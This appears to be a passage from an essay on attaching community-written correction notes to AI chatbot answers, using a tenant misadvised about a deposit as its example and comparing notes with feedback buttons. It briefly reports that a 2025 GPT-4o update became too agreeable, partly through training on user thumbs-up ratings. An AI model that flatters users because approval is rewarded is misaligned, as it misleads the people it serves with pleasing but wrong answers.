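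Some questions, such as whether the tenant should apologise to the landlord for shouting, are too personal for a general note to settle. An agreeable assistant can do the most to keep people from making amends in these conversations. Many corrections can't be reused even on X, where Arora and colleagues set aside about half of their English-language notes because those notes depended on a particular account, image or video. For a quarrel, a group chat with someone who knows both people would probably help more than a library of notes.

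### Why a company might refuse

X and Meta attach notes mostly to what their users write, but notes on an assistant's answers would point out the company's own mistakes inside its product. Lawyers might worry that displaying a note proves the company knew about an error, and that a bad note could introduce another error. The company would also have to explain to users why strangers' notes were appearing in a chat that had felt private.

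The company could address some of these worries by showing notes only to people who turn them on. A visible correction system might also attract hospitals or schools that need to show they have checked what they use, and it would give the company free research from lawyers and others who know local rules. But it would be easier for a company that receives a good note to correct the assistant and never show the note. The next tenant would get a better answer, but there would be no public record of the mistake and no way to tell whether the correction was right.

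Outsiders could try to add notes without the chatbot company's permission. Forethought's design runs in the browser, so an extension could place a card beside an assistant's answer as it would beside a news article. Users would then have to let another organisation's software read their chats, and browser extensions don't work inside phone apps. Forethought also expects that most people wouldn't care enough to install such a tool, and suggests building it into platforms that people already use, which for chatbots would require the companies' cooperation.

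### What feedback buttons do

Assistants already have a way to report a bad answer, usually a thumbs-down button with space for a comment. Reporting is quick and needs no agreement from anyone else, and the company can see the whole conversation, which is an advantage over a public note. But the report goes only to the company. If the tenant learns from a small claims judge that the advice was wrong and presses the button, another tenant could still get the same advice that afternoon.

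The button also relies on the misled person to notice the mistake. A tenant who is pleased to hear about the full $900 is more likely to press thumbs-up. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had become too agreeable, and said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the problem.

Companies could make the reports more useful to other people without publishing any conversations. When many users report answers to the same general question, the company could add that question to a public list, and people who know the subject could propose notes. If the company published such a list, the tenant who lost in court could help the next tenant by reporting the answer.
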